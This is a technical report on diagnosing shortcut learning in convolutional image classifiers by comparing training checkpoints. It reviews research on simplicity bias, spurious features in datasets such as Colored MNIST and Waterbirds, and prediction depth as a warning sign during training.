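# Comparing training checkpoints of one run to diagnose shortcut learning in convolutional networks

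## Convolutional networks, checkpoints and shortcuts

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes an image and outputs a label, such as "landbird" or "seven". Its rules come from training, which adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its labels for a set of example images match the labels people gave them. A trained network can be very accurate and still rely on the wrong feature of an image, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in pastures may detect grass instead of cows.

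Training proceeds in small steps, so a developer can save copies of the weights along the way and compare an early copy with a late one. The comparison might show when the network began to depend on the grass and which of its parts are responsible. *CNNComparator* (Zeng, Haleem and colleagues, 2017) presented a visual tool for such comparisons. How much a developer can conclude from them depends on some assumptions about how networks learn.

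### From pixels to a label

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers: the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters over these grids. A filter is a small block of weights, usually a few pixels wide, with one added constant, the bias (no relation to a biased dataset). At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and sums the products and the bias. Most networks then replace a negative result with zero:

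activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A filter one pixel wide can serve as a yellow detector with just four numbers, such as weights of 1 for red, 1 for green and −2 for blue, and a bias of −1. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pure yellow pixel (red 1, green 1, blue 0) gives 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. Pure red, green, blue, white and black pixels all give zero once negative results are set to zero. Detecting beaks would take many filters in several layers.

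In this report, a channel is the map of one filter's responses across the image, and a neuron is a single position in that map. A neuron's value for a given image is its activation. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), an interactive teaching tool, draws each whole map as one "neuron".

The next layer takes these channels as its input, and so on through the network. Wang and colleagues describe the usual progression from edges in early layers to recognisable parts, such as car headlights, in later ones. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The network predicts the class with the highest number.

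### What a run changes and what a checkpoint keeps

A training run starts from random weights. The network labels a small batch of images, and a loss function measures its error, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Backpropagation then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. The training algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch. Training changes the weights but not the layout of layers and filters.

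The loss depends only on the label, not on how the network reached it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses birds as an example, noting that training supplies images and labels but no definition of a waterbird. If a filter that detects yellow lowers the loss, training strengthens it just as it would strengthen a filter that detects beaks.

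A checkpoint, which some papers call a "snapshot", is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of the run. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, shows a general checkpoint with four entries: the epoch, the weights, the latest loss and the state of the optimizer, which is the routine that updates the weights. Resuming training requires the running quantities that the optimizer keeps, but comparing checkpoints requires only the weights. The file contains no activations, but a researcher can load the checkpoints from epochs 10 and 100, run the same photograph through both, and attribute any difference in the activations to the weights.

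### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut. It treats a trained network as a decision rule that maps images to labels, and it classifies these rules by which images they work on. Many possible rules fail even on the training images. Overfitting rules work on the training images but fail on new images from the same source. Shortcuts work on both but fail when conditions change systematically, while the intended rule still works under those changes.

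Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which stars appear in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons appear in the other two corners. A simple network without convolutions labelled new pictures of this kind very well, but did no better than chance when the objects moved, because it had learned to use their location. Shape would have worked as well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the stars were larger. Testing on pictures like the training pictures could not have shown which of the three rules the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design prevents it from taking this particular shortcut. It can still use colour or background as a shortcut.

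Dataset bias is a property of the images and exists before anyone trains a network on them. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, call a dataset biased if an attribute other than the target almost determines the label and a rule could use that attribute to classify the images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Either kind makes a shortcut possible, but the shortcut exists only if the network uses the correlation to classify.

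A network does not always use a shortcut that is available in its training data. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) made images by stacking two small pictures. The lower picture, a coat or a dress, was the core feature, the one the task is about. The upper picture was a spurious feature, which matched the label perfectly in training but had nothing to do with clothes. With handwritten digits on top, the network reached 99.95% accuracy on held-out images of the same kind, but only 50.75%, about chance, when the experimenters blanked the top half. With photographs of aeroplanes and cars on top, it still reached 98.95% after the same blanking, so blanking alone does not explain the collapse. The network relied on the digits and ignored the vehicles, although both matched the label perfectly in training. Murali and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if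 the network relies on it and benign if it does not, and stress that the answer can change with the network as well as with the data.

### Tinted digits, pasted birds and the conflict set

Colored MNIST, a tinted version of the MNIST handwritten digits, is the usual test case for colour shortcuts. In the version from *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), each digit class has its own mean colour. Training images get tints close to their class's mean, while test images get random colours. *REPAIR* (2019) trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on similarly coloured digits and found that it did poorly on the original grey ones.

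Nam and colleagues measured the dependence on colour. When 99% of the training digits had the colour of their class, accuracy was 50.34% on a balanced test set, in which every digit appears equally often in every colour. Training on balanced data gave 96.41%. One in ten images in the balanced test set still has its class colour, so a network can classify it by colour alone. Without those images, accuracy was 44.83%. The remaining images form a conflict set, in which the spurious feature points to one label and the core feature to another. A network that used only colour would score zero on this set, so this one had also learned something about shape. How much it learned depended on the share of exceptions in training. Accuracy on the conflict set was 75.17% when 95% of training digits had their class colour and 28.15% when 99.5% did.

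The test case for backgrounds is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by combining bird photographs with new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the validation and test images split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard ResNet50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test data distributed like the training data, but its accuracy was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

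An average can hide much more than that. Suppose a validation set of 2,000 bird pictures has the same make-up as the training set, with 1,900 birds on their usual background and 100 on the other, and a separate conflict set has 400 pictures. The figures below are invented.

| What the network goes by | Usual background, correct of 1,900 | Other background, correct of 100 | Validation accuracy | Conflict set, correct of 400 |
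|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird, with some mistakes | 1,805 | 95 | 95% | 380 (95%) |
| Mostly the background | 1,880 | 20 | 95% | 80 (20%) |
| Only the background | 1,900 | 0 | 95% | 0 (0%) |

A developer who sees only the validation accuracy has no reason to prefer one of these networks to another. Sorting the validation images by background would reveal the shortcut if somebody had recorded the backgrounds and there were enough exceptions, but there may be none. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trains on Waterbirds both with and without the exceptions, and a validation set selected the second way would contain no conflicts between background and label, however large it was. Somebody must also suspect the cue before they can build a conflict set.

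The bird results also make it harder to separate shortcuts from overfitting. The ResNet50 of Sagawa and colleagues had 100% training accuracy in all four groups, including the rare combinations, so its failures on new images of the worst group look like overfitting. When they stopped training after a few epochs, average test accuracy was still 93.8%, but accuracy in the worst group was 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images. Those two figures are nearly equal, so there was little overfitting, and the network failed even on the exceptions it had trained on. A fully trained network can probably apply a background rule to most images and memorise the rest. The definition of Geirhos and colleagues distinguishes between rules, and one network may contain a mixture of them.

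### When the classes really do differ in colour

A network that recognises sevens by their red colour is using a shortcut, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is a seven. Buttercups really are yellow, so it is less obvious that using their colour to recognise them is a mistake.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) counts an attribute as core if it is always part of the object's definition, and as spurious if it only tends to appear alongside the object. Petals are part of a flower, so their colour seems to be core by this test, but relying on it may still be a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label "elephant". Although texture is a real attribute of animals, they fault the networks for treating it as the whole definition and disregarding shape.

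Which feature is spurious depends on the task, not just on the images. When Nam and colleagues used colour instead of digit as the target for their tinted digits, the shape of the digit became the spurious feature, and accuracy on the balanced set was 99.97%. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly notes that the background is the relevant cue if the task is to sort birds by habitat.

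Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers use the word "spurious". In 126 papers it meant that a correlation would not generalise, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it was harmful and in 53 that a human would not use it. Some papers used more than one of these meanings. Only 12 used the statistical meaning, a correlation without causation. Whether yellow petals are a spurious cue depends on which meaning is used. They are relevant to the task and people use them, but the correlation fails to generalise when another species also has yellow flowers.

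In practice, one can decide whether a rule is a shortcut by specifying the task and the images on which the network has to succeed. Suppose a network identifies buttercups by their yellow color, and every other species in the training set is blue or white. If the network will later have to classify daffodils, the rule is a shortcut in the full sense, because validation accuracy stays high but the rule fails in use. If the training set included daffodils, as it did for the network in *CNNComparator* that mistook one for a buttercup, confusing the two is an ordinary error that lowers validation accuracy. If the network will only ever classify the original species, it is hard to see an objection to relying on color.

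### The argument for comparing checkpoints

Anyone with a conflict set can run it through every checkpoint and see when the predictions began to follow the colour. That requires no look inside the network. Finding the layers, channels and neurons responsible is a more ambitious undertaking, and the argument that a comparison of checkpoints can do it has four premises:

1. The network learns different cues at different times.
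2. Units (channels and neurons) remain comparable from one checkpoint to another within one run.
3. A measured change inside the network can be read as a change in what the network detects.
4. What the network detects drives its prediction.

The comparison relies on Premise 1, that networks learn easy features first. Murali and colleagues, among others, hold this view. If a network learned colour and shape at the same pace, the difference between an early and a late checkpoint would include both and would not isolate the shortcut.

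Premise 2 is restricted to one run because the order of channels in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two channels, along with the matching weights in the next layer, doesn't change what the network computes. Two runs from different random starting points can therefore arrive at similar solutions with the channels in a different order, and Zeng and colleagues confined their tool to a single run because of random initialisation. Channels keep their order within a run, but a channel's role might still change during training. If that were common, subtracting channel 17 at epoch 10 from channel 17 at epoch 100 would compare two unrelated things. This would undermine claims about individual channels, though measures that describe a layer as a whole could still be valid.

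The yellow filter illustrates why premise 3 matters. Doubling its three weights and its bias, while halving the next layer's weights on its output, leaves every prediction unchanged, although the filter's four numbers move a distance of about 2.6 (the square root of 7). Lowering only the original filter's bias, from −1 to −2, moves the numbers a distance of 1, but the filter then no longer responds to any colour. If such cases were common in real training, a map of the largest weight changes would show where the numbers moved but not whether the network had learned to detect anything new.

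Premise 4 can fail even when the other three hold. A channel may respond reliably to water while later layers give its output no weight or cancel it against another channel. A researcher who found that channel could correctly say that the network represents water, but would be wrong to report a shortcut. A repair aimed at the channel would not change the predictions.

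## Which cues a network learns first

The first premise of the argument is that a network learns different cues at different times. Researchers who accept this premise usually explain it by simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-based training to find a simple rule that fits the labels before, or instead of, a complicated one. In the stacked pictures of Murali and colleagues, the network relied on digits and ignored equally predictive vehicles, which is consistent with simplicity bias.

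Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) point out in *Complexity Matters* that researchers have meant very different things by "simple", such as the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes or the amount of noise on a feature. If a simple cue is just one that networks learn quickly, then networks learn simple cues first by definition, and a developer cannot use that premise to predict whether a network will learn colour or background early.

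### Simplicity, prediction and variance

A cue can be attractive because it takes little computation, as detecting yellow does compared with detecting a beak.

It can also be attractive because it predicts the label well. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, express this in bits of information:

I = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(K − 1)]

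Here K is the number of classes and p is the share of images in which the cue matches the label, with the mismatches spread evenly over the other classes. If there are two classes and the cue matches the label in 90% of images, it carries 0.53 bits out of a possible 1.

Finally, a cue may account for much of the variance in pixel values between images. Tinting a digit changes every pixel of its strokes, while a photographer's signature in the corner of a bird picture changes very few pixels, even if it predicts the label perfectly.

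The colour of a tinted digit has all three properties. When a network learns the colour first, identifying which property was responsible requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other two constant.

### Setting simplicity and correlation independently

Qiu and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which every example is a row of inputs, each either +1 or −1. One block of inputs determines the label through a core function, a second block feeds a spurious function, and the rest are noise. The parameter λ is the share of examples in which the spurious function agrees with the label. At λ = 0.5, the spurious function is useless for predicting the label. Each input takes both values equally often, so all inputs have the same variance.

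The experimenters controlled a function's complexity through its degree, the number of inputs it uses. The harder type of function, parity, multiplies its inputs together. Flipping any one input flips the answer, so a network that has found all but one of the inputs can still only guess. The other type, a staircase, adds up increasingly long products (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on) and takes the sign of the total. A network can learn a staircase in steps. With three inputs, for example, x₁ alone gives the right answer 75% of the time. Theorists had already shown that learning time grows exponentially with degree for parities but only polynomially for staircases. Degree therefore measures complexity independently of the network's own learning curve.

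The main experiments trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on a constant supply of new examples, which rules out memorisation. Qiu and colleagues measured how closely the network's output followed each function on balanced data, where the spurious function agrees with the label half the time. They also froze everything but the last layer, refitted that layer on balanced data to predict one of the two functions, and repeated the measurement. This second measurement can detect a feature that the network has encoded but its output does not yet follow.

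With a spurious parity of degree 4, a core parity of degree 10 and λ = 0.9, the output came to follow the spurious function fully before the network had learned the core function. The gradients at the start of training explain this order. Leaving out constants, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues imply that

initial pull towards the spurious inputs ÷ initial pull towards the core inputs ≈ (2λ − 1) · n^((c − s)/2)

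where s and c are the degrees of the spurious and core functions and n is the total number of inputs. Correlation enters only as a factor between 0 and 1, while the difference in complexity is an exponent. If both functions had the same degree, the core function would have the stronger pull at any λ below 1, because it predicts the label perfectly. If the spurious function uses two inputs fewer, its pull grows by a factor of roughly n. With 20 inputs, that is enough to put it ahead even at λ = 0.6. In this setting a cue comes first because it is simple, and the correlation only has to be strong enough not to cancel that advantage.

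The strength of the spurious correlation matters more for how long the network then takes to learn the core function. Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the output's correlation with the core function reached 0.95, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy on balanced data. Simpler spurious functions caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core function caused a substantial delay. Correlation strength (λ) made little difference up to about 0.8, but training time rose steeply beyond that.

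Some arithmetic shows where much of the delay comes from. Suppose that λ = 0.9 and that the network has learned the spurious function and nothing else. Its best policy is to give a probability of 0.9 to the label that the spurious function indicates. In the 90% of examples where that label is right, the remaining error is 0.1. In the other 10% it is 0.9. The average error that drives further learning is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A network without any cue would give each label a probability of 0.5, and its average error would be 0.5. The pull towards the core function has therefore dropped to 0.18/0.5, or 36% of its normal strength. The general formula is 4λ(1 − λ):

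| Spurious cue matches the label in | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining pull towards the core feature | 100% | 96% | 64% | 36% | 19% | 4% |

Even at λ = 0.99, when the training signal for the core function was weak, the small network eventually learned that function perfectly, but it had unlimited new examples. On datasets of fixed size, slower learning of the core function was associated with worse final performance.

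Qiu and colleagues looked for the same effects in images by training a ResNet50, a convolutional network, on stacked pictures like those of Murali and colleagues. The core task was to tell trucks from automobiles, and the spurious picture matched the label 95% of the time. The spurious task was to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, a 7 from a 9, or a dress from a coat, in increasing order of difficulty. Harder spurious tasks harmed the final result less. This supports the finding about simplicity but adds little precision, because the ranking of difficulty here is a matter of judgement.

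### Colour as the largest source of variation

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) propose a different explanation for early shortcuts, which is that networks first learn whatever varies most between the training images. Their test case is a version of Colored MNIST with two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. In training, 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green. The network learned colour quickly at first, and the digit category became dominant only later.

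Li and colleagues calculated how much of the pixel variance lies between the average red and average green images, and how much lies between the averages of the two digit categories. Colour accounted for 25.43% and digit category for 16.61%.

This comparison understates the advantage of colour. The average low digit is 90% red and the average high digit is 10% red, so the two averages differ by 0.8 of the full colour difference. Variance scales with the square of a difference, so this colour difference alone gives 0.8² × 25.43%, or about 16.3%. Nearly all of the variance credited to the digits therefore comes from colour. Their shapes contribute very little, as expected, since the average of five different digits is a blur.

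Li and colleagues connect variance to learning speed through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one image changes the output for another. For a simplified two-layer network, they bound the angle between the kernel's leading directions and the directions in which the images vary most. If colour dominates the directions of greatest variation, the network should learn it quickly. The bound is loose when some images are nearly identical, as many digits of the same colour are, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the theorem.

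Even so, the experiment cannot separate the effect of variance from that of simplicity, because colour is also easier to compute. Li and colleagues also trained a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer and there are no filters that detect the same pattern across the image. How far the result applies to convolutional networks is an open question.

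A study by Park and colleagues bears more directly on variance. They laid a texture specific to each class over CIFAR-10 photographs, which show ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and varied the strength of the overlay. They fitted only a final classifier on pretrained networks, so the earlier layers could not adapt. When the texture always matched the label during fitting, the classifiers followed the texture on 60.3% of conflict images at the weakest setting and 90.3% at the strongest, although the texture was equally predictive at every setting. But a stronger overlay also hides more of the object. Even with textures that carried no information about the label, accuracy on the conflict images fell from 70.4% at the weakest setting to 52.0% at the strongest.

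In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which fine texture matters more than an object's outline, such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. They treated each image as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for gradual changes such as shading and high frequencies for fine detail. Most of an image's energy is in the low frequencies, and ResNet50s got most of their accuracy from just a few of these, even though other frequencies were more useful. When the researchers removed the lowest frequencies from both training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on images from the same source and by up to 40% on artificially fogged images. On CIFAR-10, where outline matters more, the gain on images from the same source was only 0.6%.

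If predictive value decided what a network learns, the network should have preferred the finer detail from the start. Variance could explain these results, but so could simplicity, the explanation Şirin and colleagues favour. On their account, the low frequencies are a small set of simple features, and the fine detail is a large set of difficult ones. The accuracy figures come from fully trained networks, so they cannot show which cue was learned first. Şirin and colleagues also use "shortcut" more broadly than Geirhos and colleagues do, since they apply it to a rule that lowers accuracy even on images from the same source as the training images, and such a rule is partly just a poor one.

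### Separate neurons, and a cue that stays

In the small networks that Qiu and colleagues studied, neurons mostly did not switch from one cue to another during training. If they had, knowing that a network learned colour before shape would help little. Some neurons developed large weights on the spurious inputs early in training, and almost all of these stayed weighted towards those inputs. Others had no early spike and gradually built up weights on the core inputs. In a four-layer network, the core neurons of one layer took their input mainly from the core neurons of the layer below, and the spurious neurons took theirs mainly from the spurious neurons below.

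A neuron's role in an image network can't be read directly from its weights, so Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the neurons that received substantial weight. In a ResNet50, these neurons are normally averages of whole channels. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons received substantial weight for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in both groups. On the stacked images, the numbers were 86, 81 and 5. Removing the shared neurons lowered the score for recognising birds from 0.834 to 0.779 and left the other three scores almost unchanged.

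In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues used tinted digits to train a network that they describe only as a standard classifier, with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. They then refitted the output for digits and for colour with a penalty on large weights. Only four neurons kept a role, three for the digit category and one for colour.

A penalty of this kind favours solutions with few neurons, so some of the clean separation between neurons comes from the method. The counts show which neurons suffice to read out a feature, but not that the original output relied on those neurons or that the other 28 carried no information about colour. Li and colleagues also assume separate subnetworks in their theory rather than deriving them. The input weights of the small networks give more direct evidence, but from data in which the core and spurious features are separate inputs, whereas the colour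 and shape of a petal in a photograph occupy the same pixels.

Where the separation does hold, the network can learn the core feature without losing the neurons that detect the spurious one. With a strong correlation, Qiu and colleagues could still recover the spurious feature after long training, and the weights on its neurons stayed high in both layers. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, did not change this. With a weak correlation, around λ = 0.6, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the core one.

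The loss function explains why a strongly correlated cue stays. Suppose the output is the sum of a core part with strength γc and a spurious part with strength γs. The two parts reinforce each other in a share λ of the examples and oppose each other in the rest, so the average loss is

L = −λ log φ(γc + γs) − (1 − λ) log φ(γc − γs)

where φ turns a score into a probability. At λ = 0.9 and before any core learning, the value of γs that minimises this loss is about 2.2. Even when the core part alone would make the network more than 99.999% confident, the best value is still about 1.1. A network that can recognise the object almost perfectly still lowers its loss slightly by also consulting the background, and gradient descent has little reason to remove the cue.

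The last layer is therefore a natural place to repair the network. When Qiu and colleagues refitted it on balanced data, the ratio of the average weight on core neurons to the average weight on spurious neurons rose from 1.58 to 57 in the parity task and from 1.79 to 17 in the staircase task. The neurons that detected the spurious feature were still there, but they now had little effect on the output.

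### Making the cue unreliable early in training

If the order of learning matters, changing what a cue predicts at the start of a run should change the finished network. Park and colleagues tested this with artificial images that combined four shapes with four textures, using shape as the label. When texture strongly predicted the label throughout training, a small convolutional network reached 89.4% accuracy on images in which texture matched shape. On conflict images, in which texture and shape indicated different classes, it reached 5.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and chose the texture's class 87.9% of the time. When textures were random at the start of training, the network reached 87.7% on matched images and 81.2% on conflict images.

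Blurring or otherwise degrading the images at the start was not an adequate substitute, because the degraded texture still predicted the label. The texture's reliability was the decisive factor, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that the slowdown depends on λ.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues pretrained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits with textured strokes, then trained it for one epoch on images whose textures strongly favoured the right label. The more often texture had matched the digit during pretraining, the less accurate the network was on conflict images, where the two disagree. Accuracy was 63.3% when texture had matched the digit in 25% of the pretraining images, 12.5% when it had matched in 75%, and 3.2% when it had matched in all of them.

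The result was less encouraging on photographs. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with textures of varying reliability, then continued training on images where the texture was a strong shortcut. The table gives accuracy on conflict images, averaged over both networks and three random starting points.

| Texture matched the label early in training | Before the shortcut-rich phase | After 1 epoch of it | After 48 epochs |
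|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The early training had made a difference, but a single epoch removed most of it, so a good start did not protect these networks against a later shortcut. In the first row, the share of conflict images on which the networks chose the texture's class rose from 6.8% to 82.7%. Perhaps the four artificial shapes were easy enough for the network to learn thoroughly before the texture became useful, whereas these networks, judging by their accuracy of 30.5%, still recognised the CIFAR-10 objects poorly.

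### When the order breaks down

The clearest examples of networks learning the shortcut before the object come from tasks in which the shortcut is far easier to learn. Qiu and colleagues argue that this is also true of the usual test cases, including tinted digits and Waterbirds. If researchers mostly study datasets with trivially easy shortcuts, they will mostly find that networks learn the shortcut first.

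When Qiu and colleagues used staircase functions instead of parities, the network learned the core and spurious functions at the same time, starting with the low steps of each. This makes sense because the first step of a long staircase is no harder than the first step of a short one. They consider staircases a better model of real images than parities, since real features also build on simpler ones and the loss curves look more like those from real images. A bird's silhouette may well have easy first steps too, such as a patch of dark pixels in the middle of the picture.

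The researchers also made a harder set of stacked images, with cats and dogs as the core feature and trucks and automobiles as the spurious one. The spurious picture matched the label in 95% of the images. After every epoch, they paused training and used the network's current state to try to identify the conflict images, the 5% where the two didn't match. They used existing methods that depend on the network learning the shortcut early, including *Just Train Twice* and SPARE, which groups training images by an early network's outputs. They scored each attempt by dividing the number of correctly identified images by the number in the guessed group, the true group, or both. The score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch. The same methods succeeded on data with a much easier spurious feature, so the likely cause is that the network never went through a stage in which it relied on the shortcut alone.

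A network may also encode the core feature well before it relies on that feature for its output. When Qiu and colleagues refitted only the last layer on balanced data, the gain in performance was largest early in training. The refitted layer could use only what the earlier layers already encoded, so those layers must have held more information about the core feature than the original predictions reflected. Cues can therefore come to dominate the output in a different order than the network encodes them.

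Pretraining shifts the order further. Developers often start with a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs and adapt it to their own task, which is called fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues note that such networks often encode the core feature very well from the start. In their experiments on Waterbirds and stacked images, pretrained networks followed the spurious feature much less throughout training than networks with random starting weights, which did not learn to recognise the birds in Waterbirds at all. In a typical Waterbirds run, the network therefore gains much of its ability to recognise shapes before the developer saves the first checkpoint.

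In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Park and colleagues, reliance on a shortcut grew late in training, but only after they had changed the training images. A late rise on unchanged images would be a more serious problem for the premise that this reliance develops early. In the small networks of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, learning of the spurious feature levelled off once the output followed the core feature more closely than the spurious one.

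Batch size may also affect the timing. Li and colleagues model each training image as a player in a game. Its strategy is to push the network towards either the core or the shortcut subnetwork, and its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. Under their assumptions, computing every update from the whole training set leads all images to the shortcut strategy in the long run, while small random batches lead them to the core strategy. In their experiment with tinted digits, the gradients still grouped the images by colour after training on the whole set at once, but grouped them by digit category after training with batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.10% and 98.06% respectively, but the test images had the same colour bias as the training set, so the difference of one percentage point is weak evidence about shortcuts. Adding noise to the images increased the reliance on colour.

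### When to save checkpoints

The premise that a network learns the shortcut first holds best when the cue is much simpler than the object and matches the label most of the time. In that case, the usual comparison of an early checkpoint with a late one can be misleading. If the network learns colour early and keeps it, both checkpoints contain the colour detector, and the difference between them mostly reflects what the network learned about shape. Comparing the starting weights with an early checkpoint is a better way to find the parts that carry the shortcut. Comparing early and late checkpoints helps show whether the network later learned the object and whether its output came to rely on it.

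Saving once per epoch is probably too coarse at the beginning, because most of the change in the CIFAR-10 experiment took place within one epoch. A sensible schedule would save the untrained weights, then save after 10, 20, 40, 80 updates and so on, and switch to regular intervals after the first few epochs. These numbers are only a suggestion, but growing intervals put most of the checkpoints where simple cues are likely to appear. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained network should save the pretrained weights as the first checkpoint. If the training images change during a run, the schedule should restart then.

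A conflict set lets the developer choose checkpoints to compare by their behaviour rather than their epoch number. In a task with two classes, accuracy on the conflict set starts near 50%. If it falls far below that and later recovers, the network relied mainly on the shortcut for a time, and the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy is the one to compare with the starting weights. If it falls and stays low, the developer can use any checkpoint after the fall, though an earlier one contains fewer unrelated changes. If it rises steadily from the start, the network may have learned both cues together, as it did with the staircases. In that case, no pair of checkpoints would isolate the shortcut, however closely spaced they were.

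## Prediction depth as a warning sign during training

Murali and colleagues propose prediction depth as a warning sign that developers can check on ordinary training images, without a conflict set. Prediction depth is the earliest layer after which a network's answer for an image no longer changes. They argue that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature, and that networks learn easy features both early in training and in their early layers. A large group of images with very low prediction depths in the first epochs is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut.

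### Finding the layer where the answer settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced prediction depth in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021). To calculate it for an image, a developer loads a checkpoint, runs a set of labelled training images through the network and stores their activations at every layer. The developer then runs the image through the same network. At each layer, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier assigns the image the most common label among the k stored images with the most similar activations. Murali and colleagues use 29 neighbours and report that any number from 5 to 30 gives similar results. For large images, they first shrink each channel to 8 × 8 values.

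If f_ℓ(x) is the label that the neighbours give to image x at layer ℓ, the prediction depth is

PD(x) = min { ℓ : f_i(x) = f_ℓ(x) for every later layer i }

Baldock and colleagues also require this answer to match the network's own prediction. Neither version uses the true label, so an image can have a low depth and a wrong answer.

Suppose a network with six layers has to classify a photograph of a waterbird on land. The votes below are invented.

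| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished network, votes for "waterbird" out of 29 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 10 | 23 | 27 |
| Finished network, answer | landbird | landbird | waterbird | landbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| After one epoch, votes for "waterbird" out of 29 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

In the finished network, "waterbird" first gets a majority at layer 3 but loses it at layer 4. It has the majority again from layer 5 onwards, so the depth is 5. A waterbird on water might get a majority for "waterbird" at every layer, which would give it a depth of 1.

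The bottom row shows a problem with half-trained networks. The formula alone gives a depth of 6 after one epoch, but the votes at layers 4 and 5 are almost evenly split. Murali and colleagues therefore treat a vote between two classes as invalid if either class's share is less than 0.1 from one half, which means 12 to 17 votes with 29 neighbours. If any of the last three layers has an invalid vote, the image's depth is undefined.

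A histogram of the prediction depths of all images, with a separate bar for images whose depth is undefined, summarises one checkpoint. The second premise of the argument for comparing checkpoints was that channels keep their roles during training. Comparing histograms from different epochs does not require this, because the developer stores new activations for each checkpoint and swapping two channels would not change which images are most similar.

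Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on each of four image datasets and recorded the training step after which a network's answer for a held-out image no longer changed. On average, answers settled earlier for images with lower prediction depths. An image's prediction depth was also similar across random initializations.

### Harmful and benign spurious features

Murali and colleagues also give a formal version of their distinction between harmful and benign spurious features, based on the difficulty of the task. If Ψ is the difficulty of predicting the labels for a given network, measured for example by mean prediction depth, a spurious feature is harmful when

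Ψ(training data) < Ψ(training data with the spurious correlation broken)

In other words, the network finds the task easier with the spurious correlation than without it. Otherwise, the feature is benign.

In an example from Murali and colleagues, even digits have a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits have one in the bottom right. A fully connected network can learn to use the position of the patch. The patch is benign for a Deep Sets network, which cannot use its position because it processes the pieces of an image separately and combines them without regard to order.

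They tested the distinction with the stacked pictures described earlier, known as Dominoes datasets. They ranked the component datasets by mean depth, trained ResNet18s on six combinations, and measured core-only accuracy, the accuracy with the upper, spurious half blanked. Before blanking, accuracy was at least 98.9% for every combination.

| Spurious upper picture (mean depth) | Core lower picture (mean depth) | Core-only accuracy |
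|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (6.8) | Clothes (3.9) | 98.95% ± 0.30 |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothes (3.9) | 50.75% ± 2.96 |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.30% ± 1.08 |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 50.48% ± 2.64 |
| Vehicles (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% ± 0.66 |
| Japanese characters with a patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% ± 20.03 |

The network ignored the vehicles in all three of their combinations. It relied on the digits when they were the easier half, whether they were the spurious or the core feature.

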